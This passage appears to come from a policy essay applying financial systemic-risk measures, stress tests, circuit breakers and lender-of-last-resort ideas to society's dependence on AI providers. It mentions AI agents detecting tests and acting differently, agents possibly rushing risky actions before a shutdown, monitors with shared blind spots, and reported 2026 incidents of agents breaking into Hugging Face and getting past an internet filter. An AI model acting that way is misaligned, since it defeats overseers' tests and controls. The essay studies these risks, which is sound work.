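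SRISK is also generally too low because of how it defines a capital shortfall, according to a research note from the Federal Reserve (2020). For example, a bank with an even chance of a capital surplus of 10 or a shortfall of 6 would have an SRISK of zero, because the surplus outweighs the shortfall. If the surplus counted as zero, the expected shortfall would be 3. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) point out that SRISK relies on share prices, with little checking against firms' financial statements.

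### Why share prices miss harm to AI users

Many AI developers have no publicly traded shares, so nobody can calculate these measures for them. Other developers belong to companies such as Alphabet, whose share price mostly reflects its other businesses.

SRISK would also be zero for a provider with little debt, even if every hospital in a country depended on its model. If a company has debts of 20 and shares worth 100, a 40% fall in its share price leaves it with 60 in equity, when it needs only 6.4.

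Share prices reflect what shareholders expect to lose, which can be very different from what users lose. Suppose a hospital pays a provider $100,000 a year under a contract that limits the provider's liability to that amount. If a faulty model costs the hospital $5 million, the provider's shareholders bear at most $100,000 of that, apart from any business the provider loses. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% on the day of its outage, but the fall would presumably have been similar if the same contracts had been with toy shops instead of hospitals and airlines. And if a failed provider's customers move to a listed competitor, share prices across the market may barely change.

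The idea behind ΔCoVaR could still work with a different quantity, such as completed work. Suppose a group of hospitals completes at least 97% of its planned work on all but the worst 5% of ordinary days, and that figure falls to 80% when a model provider is down. The provider's ΔCoVaR is then 17 percentage points. This measure would be much closer to what patients care about, but data would be scarce. A provider whose service works 99.9% of the time is down for less than nine hours a year, and its customers may use AI differently by the time researchers have recorded enough outages.

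### Following a failure through a network

DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, needs no share prices. It follows losses from one firm to the firms that depend on it. Let *h<sub>j</sub>* be the share of its function that firm *j* has lost, from 0 to 1, and let *W<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of firm *j*'s function that depends on firm *i*. In each round,

new *h<sub>j</sub>* = min(1, old *h<sub>j</sub>* + Σ*W<sub>ij</sub>h<sub>i</sub>*),

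where the sum covers the firms that were newly affected in the round before. For banks, *W<sub>ij</sub>* is how much of bank *j*'s capital it would lose if bank *i* failed. DebtRank is the resulting loss to the whole network, with more important firms given more weight.

In a made-up network, a model provider carries 60% of the work of firms 1 and 2 and 20% of the work of firm 3. Firm 1 also carries 50% of firm 3's work. If the provider fails, firms 1 and 2 each lose 0.6 and firm 3 loses 0.2. Firm 3 then loses another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through firm 1, for a total of 0.5. If the three firms are equally important, the average loss is 0.57. Counting only the direct links to the provider would give 0.47.

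Now suppose one firm has a tested fallback that can do two thirds of the work the provider normally does for it.

| Firm with a fallback | Loss at firm 1 | Loss at firm 2 | Loss at firm 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Firm 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Firm 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Firm 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

A fallback at firm 1 helps most because it also protects firm 3. Firms 1 and 2 use the provider equally, so a survey of AI use alone would not show this difference.

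The table assumes that the fallback starts immediately. If the outage lasts ten hours and firm 1 needs four to switch, it loses 0.6 for four hours and 0.2 for six, or 0.36 on average. The average for all three firms is then 0.45 instead of 0.37. If the outage lasts only three hours, the fallback makes no difference.

DebtRank simplifies how losses spread, so it can count too much or too little. If some of firm 3's tasks need both the provider and firm 1, adding 0.2 and 0.3 counts some of the lost work twice. The original method can also miss losses, because each firm passes on its loss only once. Suppose a fourth firm relies on firm 3 for half its work. Firm 3 passes on its early loss of 0.2, so the fourth firm loses 0.1, but firm 3 does not pass on its later loss of 0.3. Marco Bardoscia and colleagues corrected this in 2015 by letting each additional loss spread, which would raise the fourth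 firm's loss to 0.25.

The evidence that DebtRank can rank firms before a crisis is limited. Battiston and colleagues applied it to the 22 institutions that received most of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans in 2008–10, and found that all of them became systemically important at the peak of the crisis. But they were studying a known crisis, and had to use shareholdings in place of the institutions' confidential exposures to one another. The equivalent data for AI would be the share of each firm's work that depends on each supplier, which few firms have measured.

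### A scorecard for AI providers

Regulators have a simpler method. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores large banks in five categories: size, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, complexity and activity across borders. A bank's score in each category depends on its share of the total for a sample of large banks. All five categories count equally, so

score = 10,000 × (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> + *s*<sub>4</sub> + *s*<sub>5</sub>)/5,

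where *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>5</sub> are the bank's average shares in the five categories. A bank with shares of 4%, 3%, 2%, 3% and 3% scores 300. Banks that score at least 130 count as systemically important worldwide and must hold more capital, a requirement with no obvious equivalent for AI providers.

The Committee published this method in 2011, so it wasn't available to rank banks before the 2008 crisis. Its record since then is mixed. Credit Suisse was on the list when it had to be rescued in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed the same month and was not on the list, although US authorities considered its failure dangerous enough to guarantee all its deposits.

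A similar scorecard for AI could use a provider's share of users' work, the number of other services that call its models and the number of countries it serves. It would need a different measure of how hard a provider is to replace, because the Basel method uses a bank's share of activities such as payments, and a large AI provider may be easy to replace. Suppose providers A and B each handle 30% of a country's hospital work. A's customers can switch to another provider in an hour, while B's need a month. In a ten-day outage, the country would lose the equivalent of 0.3 hours of all its hospital work if A failed and 72 hours if B failed.

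The weights are also a matter of judgment. As Nagaraj and Lee argue, there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a lost dollar and a broken rule. Combining them into a single score requires choosing a rate anyway, so regulators should publish the separate figures too.

### Expected harm from a single agent

Nagaraj and Lee also adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt it would lose, times the amount owed. For an AI agent, the formula becomes

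expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × reach.

If each step carries a chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If *h* is 0.4%, that chance is 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk when *h* is small, but their own formula gives slightly less than double.

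Severity is the size of the damage times the share that nobody can undo. If staff notice 90% of harmful actions in time and can reverse 80% of those, 28% of the damage remains. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems an action can affect, including through permissions the agent doesn't normally use.

Multiplying the three factors' averages can badly underestimate average harm, because an attack can raise all three at once. Suppose an attack raises each factor to five times its usual level on one day in ten. Each factor then averages 1.4 times its usual level, and multiplying the three averages gives an estimate of 2.7 times the usual harm. But harm on attack days is 125 times the usual level, so the true average is 13.4 times the usual level.

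In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer service agent, attackers targeted 3% of sessions. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true expected loss was $1,775, 2.12 times as much. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, about 210 times the true expected loss. These numbers, like the others in the paper, are illustrative. They show how large the error from multiplying averages could be, but they don't measure how dangerous any real agent is.

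### Stress tests

Averages are a poor guide to the worst cases, so bank supervisors also use stress tests to calculate whether a bank would survive a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession. The results depend on the measure of safety. According to a study that Brownlees and Engle cite, bank rankings from US stress tests were similar to SRISK's when they were based on capital relative to total assets, but very different when the assets were weighted by risk.

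A supervisor could ask firms to show how much work they could still do if a model provider were down for a day, a week or a month. The answers would supply the figures needed to calculate DebtRank. The supervisor should test all the firms at once, because a backup provider that can take on one new customer may not have room for a hundred.

Nagaraj and Lee think reverse stress testing matters more for AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. A reverse test starts with a failure and works backward to what could cause it. In the made-up network, suppose firm 3 can't operate if it loses half its work. That would happen if the provider failed, or if firm 1 failed for reasons unrelated to AI. A list of firm 3's direct suppliers would not reveal the first danger, because it would show the provider carrying only 20% of firm 3's work.

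Unlike loans, some AI agents may detect that they are in a test and behave differently, as Nagaraj and Lee note. Switching off a provider avoids this problem because it mainly tests the people and systems that remain.

### What data already exist?

The most common figures measure adoption. Cecchetti and colleagues report that 13% of EU companies outside finance used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. The share was above 25% in Denmark and Sweden but below 4% in Greece, Poland and some other countries. These figures count a company that uses AI to write advertisements the same as one that needs it to run its warehouses. They can also miss employees who use AI tools without their employer's approval.

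The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report proposed indicators for financial firms, covering reliance on outside suppliers and correlated behavior in markets. Many of these indicators measure systemic risk only indirectly.

The best official data on dependence may come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, the registers also record how easily the firm could replace the supplier and which subcontractors the service depends on. European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical enough to oversee directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist model developer such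 as OpenAI or Anthropic.

This omission doesn't necessarily mean that financial firms make little use of those developers' models. A bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud may have a contract only with Microsoft. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that financial supervisors have no authority over the main AI developers.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The company must then report serious incidents, identify the suppliers behind its most important services and test those services in severe scenarios. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies.

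Researchers have tried to map AI supply chains from public information. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, recorded 262 data sets, models and applications, and 356 links between them. Such a map can show that two applications use the same model, but not how much each relies on it. DebtRank would need a figure for that reliance for every link.

### The insurers' accumulation problem

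Insurers have a financial reason to find these links. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the failures are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. Insurers call this build-up of losses from a single cause "accumulation".

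In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider reliance on a few foundation models the clearest new problem for insurers, because one failure could cause many losses at once. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer but cannot easily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers.

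To estimate accumulation, an insurer has to know which customers depend on the same provider. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 customers do, each loses $25,000 an hour when the provider is down, and their policies pay only after the first eight hours. A 24-hour outage would cost the insurer $160 million, while a six-hour outage would cost it nothing. If another 300 customers depend on the provider through their software vendors, the 24-hour outage would cost $280 million.

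Insurers may not know which AI losses their policies cover. Leung and colleagues describe "silent" exposure, in which an older policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. Their study describes insurers' public statements, which may differ from the wording of their contracts.

The insurance industry has estimated losses from related risks, such as outages. In 2018, Lloyd's of London and the modeling firm AIR estimated that an outage of three to six days at a leading US cloud provider would cost American businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. After the CrowdStrike outage, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10–20%. Neither estimate covers a model that keeps running but gives wrong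 answers. To estimate those losses, an insurer would also need to know how many customers acted on the answers before anyone noticed.

Insurers could also make the same mistakes as one another. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, notes that insurers reusing the same models come to depend on shared predictions. If several of them used the same model to estimate their customers' reliance on AI, they could all underestimate it.

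### Time to switch and hidden suppliers

*Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar split in financial research. Some measures use confidential data to study one source of risk in detail, while others use market data to produce a single figure that isn't derived from any particular theory. In a 2016 interview about the survey with the Global Network for Advanced Management, one co-author said that no method could yet capture all the risk in a system, and that researchers could not develop one while the data they needed were unavailable.

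For AI, the most important missing figure is the time users need to switch to another provider or to manual work. The DORA registers record how difficult firms think it would be to replace a supplier, but not how long switching took in a test. A firm can measure this by blocking its own connection to a provider and timing how long its staff take to restore normal work.

Dependence through subcontractors is harder to find. Suppose a bank has ten software vendors, and each has an independent 30% chance of using a certain model without telling the bank. The chance that at least one does is 97%. In the made-up network, if a vendor used the provider for another 30% of firm 1's work, the average loss with no fallbacks would rise from 0.57 to 0.72. Blocking firm 1's own connection to the provider wouldn't reveal this, because the vendor's servers would still be connected to it.

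Real outages can expose some of these links. If supervisors collected firms' incident records for the hours when a provider was down, they could look for firms that had problems but no contract with it. Some of those problems would be coincidences, but a firm that had trouble during several of the provider's outages would probably depend on it indirectly.

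## Are there AI counterparts of capital buffers, circuit breakers and lenders of last resort?

A supervisor who knows which firms depend on an AI provider still needs a way to limit the damage if that provider fails. In finance, capital absorbs a bank's losses, circuit breakers stop trading when prices fall too fast, and central banks lend to banks that run short of cash. Cecchetti and colleagues propose recalibrating capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening circuit breakers and adapting central banks' lending facilities to account for AI, though they say each step needs more analysis. These changes would help the financial system cope with AI, but a hospital that depends on a model would need its own safeguards.

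### Why AI agents have no equivalent of capital

Capital is a bank's own money, so its creditors lose nothing until losses have used it up. Banks expect some loans to go bad every year and cover those losses from what they charge borrowers, while capital covers the additional losses in much worse years. The international formula for credit risk is designed so that a bank can cover its losses in all but one year in a thousand. If a bank expects to lose 2 in an average year and would lose 10 in a one-in-a-thousand year, it needs 8 in capital.

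Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing like this can exist for AI agents, partly because the harms agents cause, unlike a bank's losses, can't be measured in a common unit.

Capital is also interchangeable. A dollar of it covers a dollar of loss from mortgages or from fraud. If ρ(*X*) is the capital a bank needs for a set of investments *X*, adding an amount *m* in cash reduces the need by exactly *m*:

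ρ(*X* + *m*) = ρ(*X*) − *m*.

The harm that one control on an AI agent prevents depends on the other controls in place, so controls can't simply be added up as capital can. Suppose human reviewers stop 80% of an agent's harmful actions, and a rollback system can undo half of the damage from the rest. Rollback alone would remove 50 of every 100 units of harm, but with the reviewers in place it removes only 10, because only 20 are left. Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with a set of acceptable combinations of controls. If at most 5% of the harm may remain, a firm could stop 90% and undo half of the rest, or stop half and undo 90% of the rest. Stopping 70% and undoing 70% of the rest would exceed the limit, because 9% would remain.

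Their last reason is that capital works only when later income can make up the losses, and nobody can take back a leaked data set. I think this is the weakest of the three. Capital doesn't undo a loss either, since the money a failed borrower spent is gone. It determines who bears the loss, and it keeps the bank open. A buffer for AI that kept hospitals and offices working could be useful in the same limited way, even if it couldn't undo the harm.

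### Staff, reserves and insurance as buffers

Spare human capacity comes closest to a capital buffer. Suppose a firm's AI handles 1,000 tasks a day and its spare staff can handle 400. During a three-day outage, the staff complete 1,200 tasks and 1,800 pile up. If the AI can handle 1,200 a day once it returns and the staff keep helping, they clear the backlog in another three days. Like capital, these staff are useful whether a power cut, a bad update or a bankrupt provider caused the outage. But they can't do work they have never learned, and a firm can't hire and train them as quickly as a bank can sell new shares.

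A provider could also hold a liability reserve, which is money set aside to compensate users. Cecchetti and colleagues want AI providers and users to have "skin in the game", meaning that they bear an appropriate share of the risk, and a reserve is one way to achieve this. The reserve would have little effect if contracts limited what the provider owed. It would also have to be very large, because a shared fault can lead to claims from all the provider's customers at once.

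Insurance moves the loss to a company with more money, but if many of that company's customers rely on one model, a single fault in the model could lead many of them to claim at once.

| Buffer | Long outage | Wrong answers found later | Leaked patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare staff | Keep some work going | Can help correct them | Cannot retrieve them |
| Rollback | Little help | Can undo some changes | Cannot retrieve them |
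| Reserve or insurance | Pays some costs | Pays some costs | Pays compensation |

A regulator that wanted something like a capital requirement could set a minimum amount of essential work that a firm must be able to do without AI. Supervisors would have to test this ability, because it doesn't appear on a balance sheet.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

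A trading halt gives traders time to check the news, raise cash and look for bargains. It works only if a number such as a share index shows trouble at once, and if an exchange can stop everyone together. Waiting also has to be fairly harmless, as it is for an investor who can't sell for 15 minutes but still owns her shares.

Trading halts can make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders may sell earlier for this reason and make prices more volatile. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the main index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. Regulators suspended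 the rule after four trading days.

The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear the second. But Chinese investors were also worried about the currency and the economy, so some would have sold anyway. In March 2020, the US market hit the 7% threshold on four days and never reached the next one, at 13%. An industry working group later concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on the design of the halt, especially the distance between thresholds.

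### Slowing or stopping AI agents

An operator can limit how many actions an agent takes per minute. Unlike a circuit breaker, this rate limit applies all the time, so nobody has to notice a problem first. It has to cover the whole fleet, though, because a thousand agents limited to ten actions a minute each can still take 10,000 in total.

Releasing updates in stages also limits the damage from a fault before anyone knows about it, but this helps little once everyone has the update.

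Shutting agents down is more like a market halt, but it causes problems that a market halt doesn't. Suppose a service normally receives 90 requests a second and can answer 100. If it stops for 15 minutes while requests queue, 81,000 will build up. Once it restarts, it can answer only ten queued requests a second on top of the new ones, so it needs two and a quarter hours to catch up. An agent may also stop halfway through a job, for instance after taking money out of one account but before paying it into another. Operators have to plan for such cases, or the shutdown itself will cause errors.

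The main difference from financial markets is that AI has no equivalent of a price to signal trouble. An exchange can calculate a share index every second, but a model that gives bad advice may appear to be working normally. Nagaraj and Lee note that a kill switch helps only if someone detects the problem in time, and they find that adding monitors doesn't remove a blind spot the monitors share.

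Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents would rush to act before a halt, as traders do. Agents told to finish as many tasks as possible might do so if they know a shutdown is coming. A researcher could announce a shutdown to some agents but not others and compare how many risky actions each group takes in the final minutes.

### Can monitoring prevent an irreversible event?

Nagaraj and Lee have a stronger objection to relying on such controls. They divide harm into a reversible part, where monitoring and intervention work well, and an irreversible part. If irreversible events occur at random at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

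1 − e<sup>−Λ*t*</sup>.

At a rate of 2% a year, the chance is 18% over ten years. According to Nagaraj and Lee, it is the same under every runtime policy (any way of monitoring agents and intervening while they work). Only changes made beforehand, such as removing an agent's permission to send data outside the company, can lower Λ. If such a change halves the rate, the ten-year chance falls to 9.5%.

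This result rests on an assumption called commit-exogeneity, which means in effect that runtime controls don't affect the rate at which agents commit irreversible acts. The conclusion follows almost immediately, so the main question is when the assumption is true.

The assumption is plausible for an act that is complete as soon as an agent attempts it, such as posting a password on a public website, but less so for a large payment, which a bank can hold until a person approves it. If approval stops 90% of harmful payments, the rate falls from 2% to 0.2% a year and the chance over ten years falls to 2%. Nagaraj and Lee might count a compulsory approval step as prevention, since the bank builds it in beforehand, in which case the disagreement is partly about what "prevention" means. The assumption also can't hold for a complete shutdown, because agents that are switched off can't post or pay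 anything.

The result is still a useful warning against adding more monitoring when the dangerous act takes a fraction of a second. Monitoring might even make irreversible harm more likely. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort shifts it to irreversible attacks when detection of reversible ones improves. Removing a dangerous permission also keeps working as attackers improve, whereas detection has to improve too.

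### The training pauses of 2026

AI developers halted some of their own work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

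So developers can stop costly work without an order from a regulator. But OpenAI acted after incidents rather than at a threshold outsiders could check, and it decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The September incident came about three weeks after the large training run resumed, so the first pause had evidently not solved the whole problem, although the incident might have been worse without it.

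Competition makes voluntary halts harder to sustain. When an exchange stops trading, no trader falls behind by waiting, but a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause in February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors. A pause in training also doesn't help a hospital that is already using a faulty model, because that model keeps running.

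### What would a lender of last resort lend?

In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot explained how a central bank should stop a panic. His rule is usually summarized as lending freely, on good collateral, at a high rate. In the earlier example of a run, the bank owed its depositors 100 but could raise at most 70. If a central bank had lent it 90 against its sound loans, the bank could have paid all 100, and depositors who knew this would have had no reason to run. The collateral protects the central bank, and the high rate discourages banks from using these loans when they could borrow elsewhere.

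The rule assumes a bank that is solvent but short of cash. An AI provider that is down because of a power failure is similar, since its model is still sound. A provider whose model gives wrong answers is more like an insolvent bank, and lending it computing power would only help it give more of them.

A public reserve of computing power could act as a lender of last resort for AI, but it couldn't add chips during an outage the way a central bank can create money in its own currency. Suppose four providers each handle 12 units of work and the reserve can handle another 12. The reserve can replace any one provider. If two fail together, half of their customers get no service, whereas a central bank could lend twice as much. Idle chips are also expensive, although the reserve could run research that can be paused in an emergency.

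A government could keep a tested open-weight model ready as a fallback, and any number of users could copy it. They would still need computers to run it on and software that works with it. If everyone relied on the same fallback, a flaw in it could affect all of them while their usual models were down.

Lending staff works for local failures. A pool of 50 trained people could help five hospitals that need ten each, but if a shared model failed at 100 hospitals, they would need 1,000 people.

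### Would a rescue discourage firms from preparing?

Any such reserve creates moral hazard: people take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of an outage that would cost it 300, and its own backup would prevent the whole loss for 10 a year. The backup is worth buying because it removes an expected loss of 15 a year. If a free public reserve would prevent 80% of the loss, the firm's expected loss without the backup falls to 3, so it cancels the backup. A fee of 150 each time the firm uses the reserve would raise that expected cost to 10.5, just enough to make the backup worthwhile again. The fee serves the same purpose as Bagehot's high rate. The equivalent of good collateral might be proof, before the outage, that the firm had tested its own fallback.

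Regulators also try to make rescues unnecessary. Since the 2008 crisis, they have required large banks to write resolution plans, which explain how the banks could fail without stopping the services that others need. Such planning may soon matter for AI companies. At a meeting in November 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) said the surge in borrowing for AI investment could lead to defaults if AI companies' valuations or revenues disappoint, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

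A provider's resolution plan could reserve enough money to keep its models running while customers leave. If running them costs $2 million a day and customers need 30 days to switch, the provider needs $60 million that its creditors can't claim. It also needs engineers who will stay and a contract for computing power that survives bankruptcy. A failed bank's deposits can move to another bank over a weekend because they are entries in a database, but customers of a failed AI provider may have to retest their software with a different model.

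Governments have backed insurers too. When American insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, Congress created a public backstop. An insurer now pays its own losses up to 20% of its premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of the rest, up to a national limit. On the same terms, an insurer that collected $200 million in premiums one year and lost $160 million in a cloud outage the next would pay the first $40 million and a fifth of the remaining $120 million, for a total of $64 million. The government would pay the other $96 million.

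A government backstop could keep insurance available for shared AI failures. But insurers would have less reason to find out which of their customers use the same provider, so the government could require that information before it agreed to pay.

### Preparing for many failures at once

The most immediate concern in Andrew Bailey's August 2026 *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* was that advanced AI could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Bailey told financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the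 Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a smaller case of this kind. On October 20, a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions.

Authorities have taken some steps, mostly aimed at individual firms. The European Central Bank asked eurozone banks to submit plans by October 31 for dealing with threats from new AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. On October 15, the FSB published twelve recommended practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, described in PYMNTS' *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The final version is stricter about AI agents than the June draft. Firms should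 also define, based on risk, when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to UA.News' *FSB strengthens agentic AI oversight recommendations*. Requiring approval is most valuable for actions that are irreversible but can be delayed, which is where Nagaraj and Lee's assumption is weakest.

The FSB has also made AI one of its priorities for 2027 and is reviewing its work on crisis preparedness, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). None of these steps creates a shared reserve or gives anyone the power to halt AI agents across many firms.

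Cecchetti and colleagues' other proposals would mainly help authorities see and police the risks. They suggest labels on financial products that use AI, changes to the rules on insider trading and market abuse, and requirements on users' "level of sophistication". They also want supervisors to have better computer systems and enough skilled staff, and to cooperate more closely across borders. Bailey makes the related point that a country that recovers slowly from an attack can prolong the trouble for others that share its providers.

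Firms' recovery plans can each be sound and still fail together if they rely on the same help. Suppose 20 banks each plan to hire the same specialists to rebuild their systems after an attack. The specialists can work on four banks at a time and need five days for each group. Each bank expects to recover in five days, but the last four would wait 20 days before work on their systems started. Someone would have to decide which banks came first, preferably before an attack.

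## How far can structural risks from AI be predicted?

Banks could book those specialists in advance if they knew when an attack would come. Nobody can predict the date, for several reasons. More data or faster computers would help with only some of these.

In some systems, a tiny difference at the start grows until it decides the outcome. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately then adds less than a week of useful forecast, and so does the next tenfold improvement. More data and computing power therefore help, but each extra day of forecast takes much more of them than the last. How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on the state the system starts in. Arrais, in *A new discovery could give the world 12 months to prepare*, describes a study of about 7,500 one-year forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming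 of the Pacific. Forecasts that began during La Niña, the cool phase, held up in all nine climate models. Those that began during neither El Niño nor La Niña did worse than a guess based on the historical odds.

A second problem is that large failures are rare. If ten years have passed without one, the yearly chance could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a failure, and heavy tails make even long records unreliable. More data would help most here, but they arrive slowly. Economists can pool crises from many countries, but countries that use the same AI models provide fewer independent cases.

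Old data can also mislead because people adapt to new policies (the Lucas critique). Similarly, a statistic becomes less informative once people have a reason to influence it (Goodhart's law). If supervisors penalize banks that send more than 40% of their AI work to one provider, some banks may buy the excess through resellers that use the same provider, which lowers the reported share without reducing their dependence. More data from before the rule would not reveal this, but new data and experiments might.

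Finally, a forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose a service's customers move their work elsewhere if the published chance of an outage is above 50%, which lowers the true chance to 10%. Otherwise they stay and overload the service, and the true chance is 70%. No published number can then be correct, however much computing power the forecaster has. If people's reactions change gradually with the published number, a correct forecast can exist, as with the navigation app's travel times. But finding it requires data on how people react, which few forecasters have.

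### Do financial crises come without warning?

Henry Paulson, Timothy Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response to the 2008 financial crisis, have all described such crises as largely unpredictable. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested this view with data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It placed a country in a "red zone" if, over the previous three years, growth in business debt was in the top fifth of cases and growth in share prices was in the top third. It defined a second red zone in the same way for household debt and house prices.

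A crisis followed within three years in 45% of the business cases and 37% of the household cases, compared with about 7% in normal times. The results were similar when the thresholds were set using only past data, and when the 2008 crisis was left out. But with any such alarm, missing fewer crises means accepting more false alarms.

| Alarm | Alarms followed by a crisis within three years | Crises that had an alarm in the previous three years |
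|---|---|---|
| Both red zones at once | 79% | 16% |
| Either red zone | 36% | 64% |
| Either zone, with lower thresholds | 20% | 82% |

The red zone is a better indicator of a country's vulnerability than of when a crisis will occur. The chance of a crisis in the first year after a business red-zone signal was only 13%. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, so someone who had correctly seen the danger and predicted a crisis for 2003 would have been too early.

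The same distinction should hold for AI. A stress test can show that half of a country's hospitals could not work without one provider, even if nobody knows when that provider will fail. Attempts to predict the timing as well, using early-warning signs such as slower recovery, often give false alarms. An AI equivalent of the red zone might combine fast growth in reliance with a fall in the work people can still do by hand. But Greenwood and colleagues could test their alarm against 50 crises, and no such list exists for AI.

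### Can researchers simulate the failures they have not seen?

An agent-based model is a computer program that gives many simulated people, firms or AI agents rules to follow and records what they do together. In 1999, Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi simulated a market in which some traders followed price trends and others traded on an asset's true value. Changes in the true value followed a bell curve, but extreme price changes were more common than a bell curve would predict, and the market alternated between calm and turbulent periods, as real markets do.

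Such a match is weaker evidence than it seems, because many sets of rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose a researcher makes 20 yes-or-no choices about how agents behave, which allows about a million versions of the model. If each of ten known patterns rules out half of the remaining versions, about 1,000 versions still fit all ten.

Models that fit the same data may support different interventions. Suppose errors in a fleet of AI agents come in bursts of ten on average. This would fit a model in which each error causes an average of 0.9 further errors in other agents, but also one in which ten agents at a time read the same false report. If the operator cuts half the links between agents, the first model predicts that bursts will shrink to about 1.8 errors on average, and the second predicts no change. Only an experiment, such as cutting the links in some fleets and not in others,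 would show which model is right.

AI agents are in one respect easier to simulate than people, because researchers can run the actual language model instead of guessing its rules, then restart the same fleet of agents many times and change one thing. The Forecasting Research Institute is using this approach with the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can predict the effects of a change. To validate a model of an AI society, researchers would have to publish its predictions for working fleets under new conditions before seeing the results. They would also have to include the people who supervise the agents, and repeat the test whenever developers released new language models or operators changed the agents' permissions.

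Even then, a simulation contains only the connections its builders know about. OpenAI believed that the agents in its hacking test were working separately. A simulation based on that belief would have included no message board, so it would not have produced the joint attack on Hugging Face.

### How good are human and AI forecasters?

Forecasters use judgment where models are missing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts or "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of accuracy). The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen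 and carbon capture.

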